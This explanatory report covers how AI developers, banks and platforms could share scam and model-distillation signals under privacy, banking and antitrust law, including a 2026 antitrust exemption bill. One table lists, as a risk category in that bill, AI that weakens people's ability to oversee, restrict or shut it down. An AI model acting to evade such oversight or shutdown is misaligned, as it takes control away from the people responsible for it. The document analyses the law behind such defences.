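Google, Meta and Microsoft develop AI models and belong to the exchange. They also run advertising, shopping, email or social media services, which produce many scam signals. Google's first contribution came from Google Shopping. None of the three companies mentions signals from the use of its AI models in its announcements about the exchange.

OpenAI joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA) in December 2025. GASA announced that OpenAI would contribute to research, an advisory board and work across industries, but did not mention the exchange. Joining GASA does not appear to bring a company into the exchange automatically, because Microsoft announced the two memberships as separate steps.

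Other evidence also suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic are outside the exchange. Neither company is among the partners listed on an unofficial copy of its home page, *A global clearing house for real-time sharing of scam and fraud signals*, although that copy seems to date from before OpenAI joined GASA. In June, Maxwell (2026) wrote in *FFIS Research* that firms developing AI models belonged to none of the 37 platforms in his study of fraud sharing. His study discusses the exchange, and he must have meant companies that specialise in AI, since Google, Meta and Microsoft were already members.

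OpenAI has an indirect link to the exchange through Scam.org, the site it launched with the Global Anti-Scam Alliance (GASA). GASA planned to pass people's scam reports from the site to the exchange, and Scam.org has since joined the exchange. These signals come from people who notice a scam, not from what OpenAI finds in scammers' ChatGPT accounts.

OpenAI could have submitted some of those findings to the exchange, such as the web addresses of Date Bait's dating sites and False Witness's fake law firms, and a registrar could have acted on them without seeing any prompts. The scammers' scripts and status reports would not fit the exchange's format. OpenAI could also check the exchange when someone asks ChatGPT whether a link is safe. If a bank had already reported the link, ChatGPT could warn the user even if the message containing it looked harmless.

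### Meta's exchange with banks

Through the Fraud Intelligence Reciprocal Exchange (FIRE), banks tell Meta about scams that their customers have encountered, which is information that OpenAI lacked in Cambodia. NatWest and Metro Bank were the first British banks to take part. Meta (2024) reported that participants shared 185 web addresses during a six-month pilot, which led it to remove about 20,000 accounts. One investigation uncovered a network that sold fake concert tickets to people in Britain and the United States.

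The signals were few compared with the exchange's 1.2 billion, but investigators could follow each address to a network of accounts. Banks also have an advantage as sources because victims complain to them, so a bank can sometimes confirm that a website took money when other companies can only see that it looks suspicious.

Meta's announcement uses the word "reciprocal" but mostly describes banks sending information to Meta. Adrian Searle, director of Britain's National Economic Crime Centre, called FIRE "Meta's scam reporting channel". Mark Tierney, who runs the industry group that supported the pilot, hoped it would give banks a better view of scams too. If a bank knew that a customer had just been talking to an account Meta had banned, it could question the customer's next large payment.

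The published result also gives only the number of accounts removed. NatWest and Metro Bank could have compared their customers' losses to ticket scams before and after the removals, which would have given some indication of whether the pilot saved anyone money. Meta has continued to use FIRE. PPC Land reports that Meta combined FIRE signals with intelligence from Visa to find fake gambling sites that used FIFA branding before the 2026 World Cup.

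When Meta announced FIRE, Business Insider wrote that banks were dealing with the fallout from Facebook scams and were "not happy about it". Americans lost $2.1 billion to social media scams in 2025, including $794 million, or about 38 per cent, on Facebook, according to US Federal Trade Commission figures cited by PPC Land. Facebook has a vast number of users, so this share alone does not prove that it does less than other platforms to stop scams.

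The banks' view that platforms lack an incentive to act has stronger support. International Business Times UK's *Mark Cuban Says Facebook Knew, and Meta Files Show It Judged Scam* (2026) reported that leaked files showed Meta had judged potential fines to be far smaller than its revenue from scam advertisements. If so, sending Meta more signals would solve only part of the problem, because the company would also need a reason to give up that revenue.

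GASA's website also cites Appeals Centre Europe, which reviews disputes over social media content. The centre examined fraud and scam content that platforms had left online after someone reported it, and found that 86 per cent broke the platforms' own rules. People choose which disputes to bring, so platforms probably don't get 86 per cent of all such decisions wrong.

### Why most platforms stay within one country

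Maxwell heads the Future of Financial Intelligence Sharing (FFIS) programme at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank. His study covers 37 platforms for sharing or analysing information about fraud. According to Salv, which runs one of the platforms, the researchers spent more than a year on interviews and workshops in 12 cities. They examined what data each platform shares, how, and with what results. Nasdaq Verafin, which sells anti-fraud software, sponsored the study and is among the organisations it covers.

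The study's best-known finding is that 91 per cent of the platforms said that sharing fraud information across borders was "very important or essential". PPC Land and Tarre both described this as 91 per cent of anti-fraud leaders, which makes the survey sound much broader than it was. The percentage probably does not cover all 37 platforms either, because 33 of 37 is 89 per cent and 34 of 37 is 92 per cent, while 30 of 33 would round to 91 per cent. The platforms exist to share information, so they can be expected to favour more of it.

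More than 60 per cent of the platforms reported little or no significant cooperation with foreign counterparts. Only Salv Bridge, which connects institutions in Britain and the Baltic states, and NFCERT, which serves banks in the Nordic countries, shared personal data about suspects across borders. Salv says the other cross-border platforms shared only statistics or risk scores, without the data behind them.

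Maxwell identifies three main obstacles. Platforms are unsure when the law allows them to send personal data abroad. They also use different categories and formats, so one country's "investment scam" may not match another's. No international body oversees the fight against fraud or sets common standards for sharing. He suggests learning from cybersecurity, where firms already have a common vocabulary for threats. He also wants pairs of countries to try out sharing arrangements that others could copy if they work.

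Governments have made more progress at home. The FATF, which sets international standards against money laundering, reported that more than 75 per cent of responding jurisdictions used public-private partnerships to share general information, such as warning signs and trends. Between 55 and 66 per cent used them to share operational information, such as case details.

The Global Signal Exchange avoids part of the legal problem through the kind of data it shares. The web address of a fake shop usually reveals much less about a person than a bank account number does, so members can share it more easily across borders. But a web address alone cannot help a bank recover a payment.

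Salv Bridge shares the more sensitive details and can report results that the exchange cannot. Its members have exchanged information more than 60,000 times since 2021, and Salv says that about half of reported cases recovered at least some of the money. One large Nordic bank raised its recovery rate from 10 to 80 per cent. Salv has an interest in publicising these figures, and "at least some" could mean a small fraction of a victim's loss. Banks could make the measure more useful by publishing how much victims lost in total in those cases and how much they got back.

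## What privacy and banking law let a firm pass on

Privacy and banking law limit who may pass on a bank account number. The limits depend on where a firm found the number and what kind of firm wants it.

Suppose a crew selling memberships in a fake gold club uses a chatbot made by an AI developer in California. The developer's investigator finds four things in the crew's account:

- the email address the crew signed up with
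- chats in which the crew asks for translations of its messages to a victim
- the victim's name, Ray Dombrowski, which appears in those chats
- the number of the bank account into which the crew told him to pay $4,000, which also appears there

She wants to warn the social network that carried the crew's advertisements, the bank that holds the account and a security firm that blocks scam websites. She also wants to know how many people saw the advertisements, how many paid and how much they lost. We first assume that everyone except the crew is in the United States.

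### Contents and records

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what American communications firms may disclose about their customers. It applies to services that let people send and receive messages, and to services that store or process data for the public.

These firms may not knowingly divulge the contents of a communication to anyone unless an exception applies. But they may give other customer records to "any person other than a governmental entity", according to the text of the law published by FindLaw.

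The crew's email address is a record, so the developer can send it to all three firms if its own privacy policy allows this. The developer has less freedom to volunteer the address to the FBI, because the act restricts disclosure to governmental entities. That restriction doesn't cover foreign police, because the act defines a governmental entity as an American federal, state or local body.

The other three items are contents. The act defines contents as any information about the substance or meaning of a communication, so copying the name and account number from the chat into a spreadsheet does not turn them into records. The card that paid for the crew's chatbot subscription is a record, and the developer may report it to the bank that issued it. But a bank would be far more interested in the account meant to receive Dombrowski's $4,000, which the developer knows about only from the chat.

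One exception allows disclosure with the consent of the person who sent the communication. The developer could argue that the crew consented when it accepted terms of service that mention sharing data to prevent fraud, but a court might not accept that. Dombrowski would probably consent, but it is unclear whether his consent would count, because he wrote some of the words in the chat but the crew sent them to the developer.

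A provider may also disclose contents when necessary to protect its own rights or property. This would fit a warning about stolen API keys better than a warning that a stranger's savings are at risk. Other exceptions let a provider report child abuse to NCMEC, disclose contents in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury, and give police evidence of a crime that it found inadvertently. The last of these would be hard to apply to evidence found by an investigator who was looking for scammers. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 allows firms to exchange technical signs of hacking, but this does not cover a scammer's bank account.

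Developers already publish extracts from scammers' chats in their threat reports. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots, those extracts need an exception too.

### Does the act cover chatbots?

Pfefferkorn (2026), in *Applying Federal Digital Communications Privacy Law to Hosted AI Models*, argues that the act applies to chatbot conversations even though it is older than the web and the user is writing to a machine. For more than 20 years, courts have treated what a browser sends to a website as an electronic communication, and have counted search queries as contents. She also points to a federal warrant for OpenAI's records that cited the act, though she concedes that the agent may have reused a template.

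Other lawyers mostly agree. Brookings' *It's time for Congress to update a 40-year-old surveillance law* lists OpenAI with Google and Verizon among the companies whose disclosures the 1986 law governs. Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain* describes a panel whose speakers thought many chatbots were probably both kinds of covered service.

These are still predictions, because Colorado Lawyer's *From Prompt to Production* (2026) found no reported decision directly on conversations with a chatbot. In June 2026 a New York judge blocked a subpoena for a user's ChatGPT records because they were legal work product, according to The Law Reporters' *Judge Blocks Bid to Access ChatGPT Records* (2026). That reasoning would protect a litigant's research, but it would not extend to a scammer's script.

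The best argument against coverage comes from a murder case in which the defendant sought messages held by Snap and Meta. The companies said the act prevented them from handing the messages over. In July 2024 a California appeal court held that the act did not cover the companies because they could access and use customers' information for their own business. The digital-rights group EFF and two other organisations have urged the California Supreme Court to overrule the decision.

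If other courts followed it, a developer that trained its models on consumers' chats might be free to send Dombrowski's details to the bank. The act might still protect business customers' chats if the same developer had promised not to use their data. Users would then have less protection against disclosure the more the developer exploited their data.

*Installing a Content Patch in the Stored Communications Act* (Pell and Salgado, 2026) proposes that Congress update the act with a modern definition of "processing services". Until Congress or a court settles whether prompts and answers count as contents under the act, a careful lawyer will probably treat them as contents.

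### Section 314(b): a safe harbour for financial institutions

Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001, gives banks a safe harbour for sharing suspicions with one another. *Voluntary information sharing among financial institutions*, in the eCFR, lists the conditions. Each institution must file a yearly notice with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, take reasonable steps to check that the other institution has filed one too, and keep the information secure. It may use the information to identify and report money laundering or terrorism, to decide whether to keep an account or make a payment, or to meet its other anti-money-laundering duties.

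Banks used to hesitate to share information about suspected fraud because the Section 314(b) rule mentions only money laundering and terrorism. On 12 June 2026, FinCEN issued guidance stating that suspected fraud qualifies. American Banker's *Banks can share fraud data in real time, Fincen says* explains that a bank does not first have to find that someone is laundering the proceeds. According to McDermott's *FinCEN clarifies the scope of Section 314(b)* (2026), banks may exchange personal details while a suspicious payment is still under way, even about people who are not customers of the bank receiving the details.

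Dombrowski's bank could therefore give the receiving bank his name, the amount and the account number within minutes. The AI developer and the social network cannot join this exchange because the safe harbour covers only financial institutions that must run anti-money-laundering programmes. A platform's payments subsidiary might qualify, but its social network would not.

An association can share under the rule only if all its members are financial institutions. A clearing house that admitted OpenAI would not qualify, although its banks could still share with one another directly.

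Section 314(b) does not stop the developer from writing to a bank, but its safe harbour would not protect either of them. When it replies, the bank can rely on the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, the main federal law on financial privacy, which lets banks disclose customer information to prevent fraud.

### What the three firms could report back

A bank that suspects a crime may have to file a suspicious activity report (SAR) with FinCEN. To avoid alerting suspects, the bank must not disclose the report or anything that would reveal its existence. The 2026 guidance left this ban in place, though banks preparing a joint report may discuss it with each other (Clyde & Co, *FinCEN Issues New Guidance on Section 314(b) Information Sharing*, 2026).

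The bank can still discuss the underlying facts where privacy law allows. It could tell the developer that 14 people had paid a total of $61,000 into the account, but not whether it had filed a suspicious activity report (SAR). An outcome form for banks should therefore ask about payments and closed accounts, but not about SARs.

A total that covers only a few people can reveal what one of them lost. If only Dombrowski had paid into the account, the total would be exactly his loss. To avoid this, the bank could combine the losses from several accounts that the developer had asked about.

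The social network would have less difficulty. The Stored Communications Act would not stop it from reporting that 41,000 people saw an advertisement, because that figure reveals neither the contents of a message nor a particular customer's record. The security firm could also report how many of its customers' computers had tried to open the scam website, unless its contracts forbade it.

Privacy law therefore does not explain why developers lacked view counts for operations such as Stop News. A platform may keep such figures to itself for commercial reasons, or may not want to spend time compiling them.

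### European data protection

Now suppose that Dombrowski lives in Lyon and that the developer's Irish subsidiary is responsible for European users' data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Dombrowski's name and messages are both personal data, and no rule lets a firm share customer records freely while restricting the contents of messages. The email address and account number are also personal data if they relate to an identifiable person, even a scammer.

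The subsidiary needs a lawful basis for each disclosure. The most likely one is "legitimate interests", and the regulation's preamble lists fraud prevention as an example. The subsidiary must show that it needs to disclose the data for that purpose and that the individual's interests do not outweigh its own.

Under this test, what a firm may share depends on the recipient. The social network needs the email address to look for matching accounts. The bank needs the account number, and perhaps Dombrowski's name, to find his payment. The security firm blocks websites, so it needs none of these details. No recipient needs the full chat, which in a romance scam may describe someone's health or sex life. The GDPR gives such information extra protection, and a legitimate interest is not enough on its own to justify disclosing it.

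Data about criminal offences also has special protection. A private firm may process it only under official control or where a law with suitable safeguards allows it. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2019 that this category includes information about criminal proceedings, even if the proceedings have not established an offence. It is less certain whether the category includes a company's private suspicion, and national laws differ. A firm can reduce the risk by describing what happened, for example "this account number appeared in a request for payment", without using the word "criminal".

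If the crew's account is at an American bank, the subsidiary also needs a legal way to send the number abroad. American banks generally cannot certify under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which is open only to companies under certain regulators, so the subsidiary would probably need a contract with EU-approved clauses. The GDPR has exceptions for important public interests and legal claims, but they suit occasional transfers better than a daily feed.

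| Information | US law, if the Stored Communications Act covers chatbots | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Crew's email address | May go to all three firms | To the social network; to the others only if they need it |
| Chat text | To none of them without an exception | A short extract if the recipient needs it; sensitive details need a further legal ground |
| Victim's name | Same as chat text | To the bank, if it needs the name to find the payment |
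| Receiving account number | Same as chat text | To the bank that holds the account |
| Views, reported by the social network | Totals allowed | Anonymous totals allowed |
| Victims and losses, reported by the bank | Totals allowed; names only under an exception, such as fraud prevention; never the existence of a SAR | Anonymous totals allowed; names only if the developer needs them |
| Visits to the scam site, reported by the security firm | Totals allowed, subject to contracts | Anonymous totals allowed |

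### The EU's new payment rules

In November 2025, the European Parliament and EU member states agreed on a Payment Services Regulation that would give payment firms a specific legal basis for sharing fraud data. Finextra's *European Council and Parliament reach agreement on new payment services regulation* reports that payment firms would have to share fraud-related information with each other.

They do not have to do so yet. Parliament's economic committee approved the text on 5 May 2026, according to MLex's *Revised EU payment services rules formally approved by lawmakers* (2026). Ecovis' *RegRally Insights* (2026) expected the rules to apply about 21 months after publication in the EU's Official Journal, between late 2027 and early 2028. Because publication had to follow the committee's vote, a full 21 months would end in February 2028 at the earliest.

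Arnal (2026), in *Sharing Fraud Intelligence under the Payment Services Regulation*, welcomes the clearer legal basis but warns that if a law lists the data that firms can safely share, they may refuse to share anything else. For example, the European Commission's 2023 draft presumed that a firm had enough evidence to share a payee's account number once two of its customers had reported fraud involving that account. A number that an AI developer found in a chat would not have met that test.

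PwC Legal's *The PSR and PSD3 move forward* (2026) lists hosting providers, very large online platforms and very large search engines among the firms outside the payment sector that the regulation also affects. Under the November deal, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it could have to repay a payment firm that had reimbursed the victim. This would give banks a strong reason to send platforms prompt, well-documented warnings. An AI developer does not fall under these rules just by offering a chatbot, though it might if it also ran one of the listed services.

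### Britain, Singapore and Australia

British banks owe their customers a duty of confidence, which a court set out in 1924. The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 relaxes this duty for firms that must follow anti-money-laundering rules. These firms may share customer information with each other if the recipient has asked for the information and has reason to think it will help, or if the sender has already decided to restrict or drop the customer over economic crime. Some firms, including banks, may also share through an intermediary such as a database. The customer cannot sue the sender for breach of confidence over sharing that meets these conditions, but data protection law still applies.

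That protection covers neither Meta nor OpenAI's chatbot business. NatWest and Metro Bank did not need it to send scam web addresses to Meta through FIRE, because such an address usually reveals nothing confidential about a bank's customer.

Singapore's central bank runs COSMIC, a platform that opened in April 2024 with six large banks. The banks may share details of customers who show specified warning signs. The platform initially covered abuse of shell companies, abuse of trade finance, and financing of weapons proliferation. It was not built for romance scams, although a scam crew might launder money through a shell company that a bank reports there. A bank that shares in good faith and with reasonable care has legal protection. Banks should not drop a customer solely because of a COSMIC alert.

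Australia went further with its Scams Prevention Framework, which parliament passed in February 2025. The framework requires companies in designated sectors to prevent, detect, report and disrupt scams, and to give "actionable scam intelligence" to the competition and consumer regulator, the ACCC. The government chose banks, telecoms companies and digital platforms that offer social media, direct messaging or paid search advertising as the first sectors. A general-purpose chatbot is none of these, although one that sold advertisements next to its answers might arguably count as paid search advertising.

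| Law or scheme | Who shares | Position in 2026 | Are AI developers covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, Section 314(b) | Financial institutions may share with one another | In force; guidance of June 2026 confirms that fraud counts | No |
| EU, Payment Services Regulation | Payment firms must share fraud information with one another | Agreed in November 2025; unlikely to apply before February 2028 | Not as chatbot providers |
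| UK, 2023 economic crime act | Firms under anti-money-laundering rules may share | In force since January 2024 | No |
| Singapore, COSMIC | Participating banks may share | Running since April 2024 | No |
| Australia, Scams Prevention Framework | Designated companies must report to the regulator | Law passed in February 2025; duties depend on designation | Not among the first sectors chosen |

All but the Australian law are built mainly around the financial sector. If the AI developer's details about Dombrowski reached any of these schemes, they would probably come through a bank or the police.

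### Who pays for a wrong signal?

Suppose the receiving account belongs to a student who answered a fake job advertisement and thought she was forwarding payments for a real company. The account number is correct, but treating her as a member of the crew would be a mistake. If the bank closes her account, she may not be able to pay her rent.

In the United States, the social network runs the smallest legal risk because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects it when it removes material in good faith. A bank that closes an account lacks that protection, although its contract with the customer probably allows closure. The Section 314(b) safe harbour covers sharing information and not telling the customer about it, but its text does not cover everything the receiving bank does next.

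The student might also sue the developer for defamation if it had called her a scammer. Many American states protect statements made in good faith to someone with a shared interest in the subject, but not malicious ones. The developer's choice of words also matters. In 2023 a federal appeals court allowed the software company Enigma to sue the security firm Malwarebytes for labelling Enigma's programs "malicious" and "threats", because it treated those words as claims of fact that Enigma could try to prove false.

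Clearing houses could also have to meet accuracy standards and face private lawsuits under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. Republicans on the House Financial Services Committee (2026) warn that the Act might apply to a database that combines consumer information if banks use the results to decide who can have an account.

In the EU, the student could seek compensation for a GDPR breach, including for distress. The Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit agency itself makes an automated decision when it calculates a score that a lender relies on heavily. The same reasoning could apply to a clearing house that gave accounts a fraud score, if banks closed accounts mainly because of that score. The GDPR restricts such decisions and, where it permits them, usually lets the person ask for human review.

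British banks record suspected fraudsters on a database run by Cifas, a fraud-prevention organisation. Customers can take disputes about these entries to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which can tell a bank to remove an entry and pay compensation. An AI developer's signal would be harder to challenge, because the student may never have used the developer's chatbot and may not know that it reported her account.

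### Is the barrier law or caution?

Companies told the House committee's staff that legal and regulatory risks prevent or discourage sharing. A telecoms firm said its regulator had fined companies for sharing information with one another, and that many companies choose not to share unless the law explicitly allows it. Another firm said a single privacy agreement had taken more than six months to negotiate.

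The committee relied on private briefings and did not identify these firms, so outsiders cannot check what they wanted to share. A company may also find it easier to blame the law than to admit it does not want to help a rival or reveal how many scams pass through its service. But sharing chat text, or anything taken from it, does carry legal risk. A developer that sent Dombrowski's account number to a bank would be relying on an unsettled reading of the Stored Communications Act.

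Caution also limits what banks share, as the history of Section 314(b) shows. Fraud offences were already among the crimes that can underlie money laundering, but banks hesitated to share information until FinCEN spelled out the connection. Its June 2026 guidance did not change the regulation's wording. Himamauli Das, a former acting head of FinCEN, said the guidance left banks with "fewer reasons not to participate", according to K2 Integrity, even though it lacks the force of law.

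FinCEN could test the guidance's effect by counting the institutions that mention Section 314(b) sharing in their suspicious activity reports. Just over 1,690 did so in the 2025 fiscal year. A sharp rise in the 2027 fiscal year, the first full year after the guidance, would suggest that uncertainty had held banks back. The count would not show how often each institution shared information or whether the sharing stopped any payments.

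Joseph Schuster, a lawyer who advises financial companies, told Congress that a safe harbour would "vastly improve" their ability to share fraud data. He is probably right about the account number in Dombrowski's case. A safe harbour limited to payment details found in suspected scam chats would let a developer warn the bank without handing over the conversation. Congress could require the developer to send only what the bank needs and to correct mistakes promptly.

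A safe harbour would help less with view counts or total losses, which firms are usually already allowed to report. Australia's approach suits those figures better, because a regulator can require companies to supply information they have little commercial reason to volunteer.

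## Antitrust law and sharing between rival AI developers

Privacy law limits what a developer may tell anyone. Antitrust law, which protects competition, adds a further risk when the recipient is a competitor. AI developers have faced that risk most directly when sharing information about distillation, which here means training one AI model on the outputs of another without its owner's permission. By April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had begun to share such information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft.

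### Why one developer sees only part of the campaign

A lab that wants to distil Claude sends it a great many questions, stores the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Anthropic forbids this, so the lab has to disguise what it is doing.

Suppose a lab wants ten million answers. It opens 2,000 accounts with each of three developers and sends 50 questions a day from each account. No account looks busier than an office worker's, but together the accounts collect 300,000 answers a day and finish in just over a month. If the developers compared records, they might find that the same few resellers had opened all 6,000 accounts.

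Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* cites a think tank's list of signals that developers could usefully exchange: account indicators, network origins, patterns of behaviour and hashed prompts. Two developers could compare hashes to check whether they had received the same prompt, but the hashes would match only if the wording was identical.

Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified in 2026 that members had taken "a fairly conservative approach under antitrust law" even to discussing how to identify distillation, and had not discussed how to counter it. He also said that American models had once led foreign ones by 12 to 18 months, and that distillation had helped cut that lead to four to six months. Foreign labs also do their own research and learn from published work, so the shorter lead cannot be attributed to distillation alone.

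The sharing that began by April does not seem to have stopped distillation. Michael Kratsios, who runs the White House science office, has said the Chinese company Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's model Fable, which came out in June, to develop Kimi K3. The three American developers do not appear to have published how many accounts they closed because of one another's signals.

### What Section 1 forbids

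Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only to agreements, so Anthropic does not violate it by deciding alone to ban a suspected distiller.

Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, describes the two standards courts use to judge agreements. Some agreements, such as fixing prices or dividing up a market, are illegal per se. A plaintiff who proves one of these need not show that it harmed competition, and the companies cannot defend it by citing its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harm. Successful plaintiffs can usually recover three times their losses.

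Sharing technical signals carries less antitrust risk than sharing business plans because technical signals do little to help rivals reduce competition. A server address will not help OpenAI set its prices, but if Google told OpenAI that it had postponed a release until March, OpenAI could safely delay its own. Mondaq also distinguishes threat indicators from information about prices, output, customers, costs or strategy.

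The table applies these rules to steps that rival developers might take against distillation. A court's answer would depend on the details.

| Step | Likely treatment |
|---|---|
| Exchange network addresses and patterns of account activity | Rule of reason, with little obvious harm to competition |
| Exchange hashed prompts | The same, if the hashes reveal nothing useful about a rival's customers |
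| Agree to refuse service to the same resellers | Riskier, because it could be a group boycott |
| Agree on a limit to how many questions a customer may send | A restriction on output, possibly illegal per se |
| Agree to release new models only to trusted partners at first | A restriction on output, possibly illegal per se |
| Agree to charge more for bulk access | Price-fixing, illegal per se |

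This helps explain why Forum members would discuss how to identify distillation but not how to counter it. They can identify it by comparing technical records, but countering it together would require them to discuss whom they serve, how much and on what terms. A public-safety purpose might not make such an agreement lawful, because according to Just Security, public-safety arguments do not fare well even under the rule of reason.

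Distillation is also more complicated than scams because a company like Moonshot, unlike a scam crew, sells AI models. Developers that jointly shut it out are shutting out a competitor, though they would have a good defence if it had broken their rules. A start-up could be shut out in the same way for merely comparing three models' answers for its own research, and it would have a stronger complaint.

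### The cybersecurity precedent

Companies had similar worries about sharing information on hackers. The Department of Justice (DOJ) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforce federal antitrust law, found that lawyers were advising companies against exchanging cyber threat information with competitors. In April 2014 the two agencies said in a joint statement that they "do not believe that antitrust is – or should be – a roadblock" to legitimate sharing. The statement dealt with technical information such as indicators and threat signatures.

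The statement could not stop private plaintiffs from suing, and some companies remained unsure. In December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, under which companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures, or help one another, for a cybersecurity purpose. Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove personal information it knows is not directly related to the threat. The act does not permit price-fixing, boycotts, or exchanges of prices, customer lists or competitive plans.

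Just Security argues that the act may have barely changed what was legal but made companies much more certain about it. The precedent therefore shows that Congress can remove a legal worry, but Just Security gives no figures for how much more companies shared afterwards.

Congress also gave the act an expiry date. The act lapsed on 1 October 2025, and Congress revived it that November. A later extension ran only to 30 September 2026, so protection for anything companies have shared since then depends on a further renewal.

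When in force, the act fits the hacking cases well. Anthropic could rely on it to give a rival the server addresses of a group that had used Claude to break into companies. The act applies less clearly to distillation. Felstead sees some merit in the argument that it already covers relevant research shared between AI labs, while Just Security says it does not cover the current risks. One obstacle is that the act's definition of a cybersecurity threat excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer service's terms. That exclusion may apply to a distiller who pays for ordinary accounts and asks questions, but it would not apply to one who used stolen accounts.

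### Guidelines withdrawn and not replaced

From 2000, companies could also consult general guidelines from the DOJ and the FTC on collaboration between competitors. The guidelines described "safety zones" for arrangements unlikely to harm competition. In December 2024, the agencies withdrew the guidelines as outdated. Andrew Ferguson, then an FTC commissioner and now its chair, voted against the withdrawal.

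The agencies asked for comments on replacement guidelines in February 2026 and closed the comment period in May, according to aicentral, in *The “Safety” Cartel*. They were still revising the guidelines in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts in *The Prompt* (2026) what the new version should cover. In September, Stanley Woodward, who was running the DOJ's Antitrust Division, was reportedly considering guidance on AI safety, but the agencies do not appear to have issued any since. In mid-November, the Chamber was still asking contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether cooperation on safety fitted within existing law or needed clearer guidance.

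A developer can ask the DOJ to review a specific plan or ask the FTC for an advisory opinion. Either can take months, and a distiller may have all the answers it wants from the developer's model by then. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act partially protects joint research, for example by limiting liability to actual rather than triple damages, but it excludes agreements that restrict output.

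### The bill of July 2026

Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks and Representatives Bob Latta and George Whitesides introduced a bill on 23 July 2026 to deal with this uncertainty. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Office of Sen. Adam Schiff, 2026) presents the bill mainly as a way for AI labs and security researchers to combat distillation by foreign adversaries.

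The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) would protect companies that exchange information or assistance about a "covered" AI security risk, or that agree to delay or limit an AI system to reduce such a risk. The bill's six categories of risk don't explicitly include scams or influence operations, but some of the wording is broad enough that it could arguably cover them.

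| Covered risk | Scams | Influence operations |
|---|---|---|
| China, Russia, North Korea or Iran steals, distils, weaponises or uses an AI system in a way that significantly threatens national security | Only if one of these states ran the scam | Possibly, if one of these states ran the operation and the threat was significant |
| AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon | No | No |
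| AI disrupts critical infrastructure, with a significant impact on security or public health | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
| AI substantially weakens people's ability to oversee, restrict or shut it down | Only on a strained reading | Only on a strained reading |
| AI improves itself in a way that creates one of the risks above | No | No |
| AI is open to unauthorised access that creates one of the risks above, or that benefits one of the four states | Only if one of these states benefited | Possibly, if one of these states benefited |

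The category on unauthorised access may be the better legal basis for sharing signals about state propaganda. It covers unauthorised "use" as well as break-ins, and when a covered state benefits, it does not require a significant threat to national security. A developer could argue that any use its rules forbid is unauthorised. The category would then cover a Russian state operation with a few hundred followers, which would be hard to class as a significant threat. A court might hold, however, that breaking a usage rule does not by itself make the use unauthorised.

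Even on this generous reading, at most three of the nine influence operations that Anthropic published in September 2026 would qualify. These are the user in Bangui linked to the Wagner Group, the users who wrote for Russian state media, and the users tied to Iranian propaganda bodies. As far as Anthropic could tell, the French advertising agency, the Turkish company and the user linked to Emirati officials did not work for anyone on the list.

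The bill would almost certainly not cover the Cambodian scam crews. A developer might argue that crews who keep opening new accounts weaken its ability to restrict access to its model, but under that reading the bill would cover anyone who returned after a ban. The hacking cases fit much better, because the bill names offensive cyber weapons.

### Safeguards and burden of proof

If sued, a company would have to prove, on the balance of probabilities, that it had acted in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk. The bill allows only an insubstantial part of the activity to serve other purposes. This could discourage mixed exchanges, because developers who discussed Chinese hackers and ordinary romance scams in the same meeting might lose protection for all of it.

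A company that received information would need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of it. The clause on exchanging information would not permit price-fixing, market division, monopolisation, boycotts, or exchanges of prices or costs. The 2015 act also rules out exchanges of customer lists and competitive plans, but the bill does not mention them. This matters because a distillation signal may well identify a customer, and developers could hardly agree to delay a model without discussing their plans.

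Before imposing a joint delay or limit, companies would have to send the DOJ written notice of the risk and the proposed restriction. Developers that wanted to cut off the same resellers would probably need to use this procedure, since the protection for exchanging information does not cover boycotts. The DOJ could ask a court to stop an arrangement if the companies failed to prove their purpose, or if the arrangement was likely to increase AI security risks overall.

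The notices would be exempt from public disclosure. Secrecy makes sense for a plan to catch distillers, who could read a published notice. But it also means a smaller developer or a customer might never learn that the largest companies had agreed to restrict access.

An earlier draft, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), would have also sent the notices to the FTC and let it seek an injunction. Under the July bill, only the DOJ receives the notices and can seek an injunction. The DOJ's Antitrust Division has lacked a permanent head. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reported in late November that Woodward was still leading the division while President Trump's nominee waited for a Senate vote.

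The bill would also leave privacy law as it is. The 2015 act authorises companies to share cyber threat indicators despite other laws, but the July bill would lift only antitrust liability. If the Stored Communications Act covers chatbot conversations, a developer would still need an exception to send a rival the text of a distiller's prompts.

### The defence bill

The sponsors tried to pass the exemption as part of the annual defence policy bill, which Congress treats as essential. The Congressional Record's *Senate Resolution 801* (2026) shows that Schiff and Banks filed a version as an amendment on 13 July, ten days before they introduced the separate bill. MeriTalk reported that the House passed its defence bill on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, while the Senate's version had stalled.

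Gold (2026) reported in September, in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, that senators had secured a narrow exemption earlier in the year. According to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, Bloomberg reported the same month, citing one unnamed person, that the legislation was now part of the defence bill.

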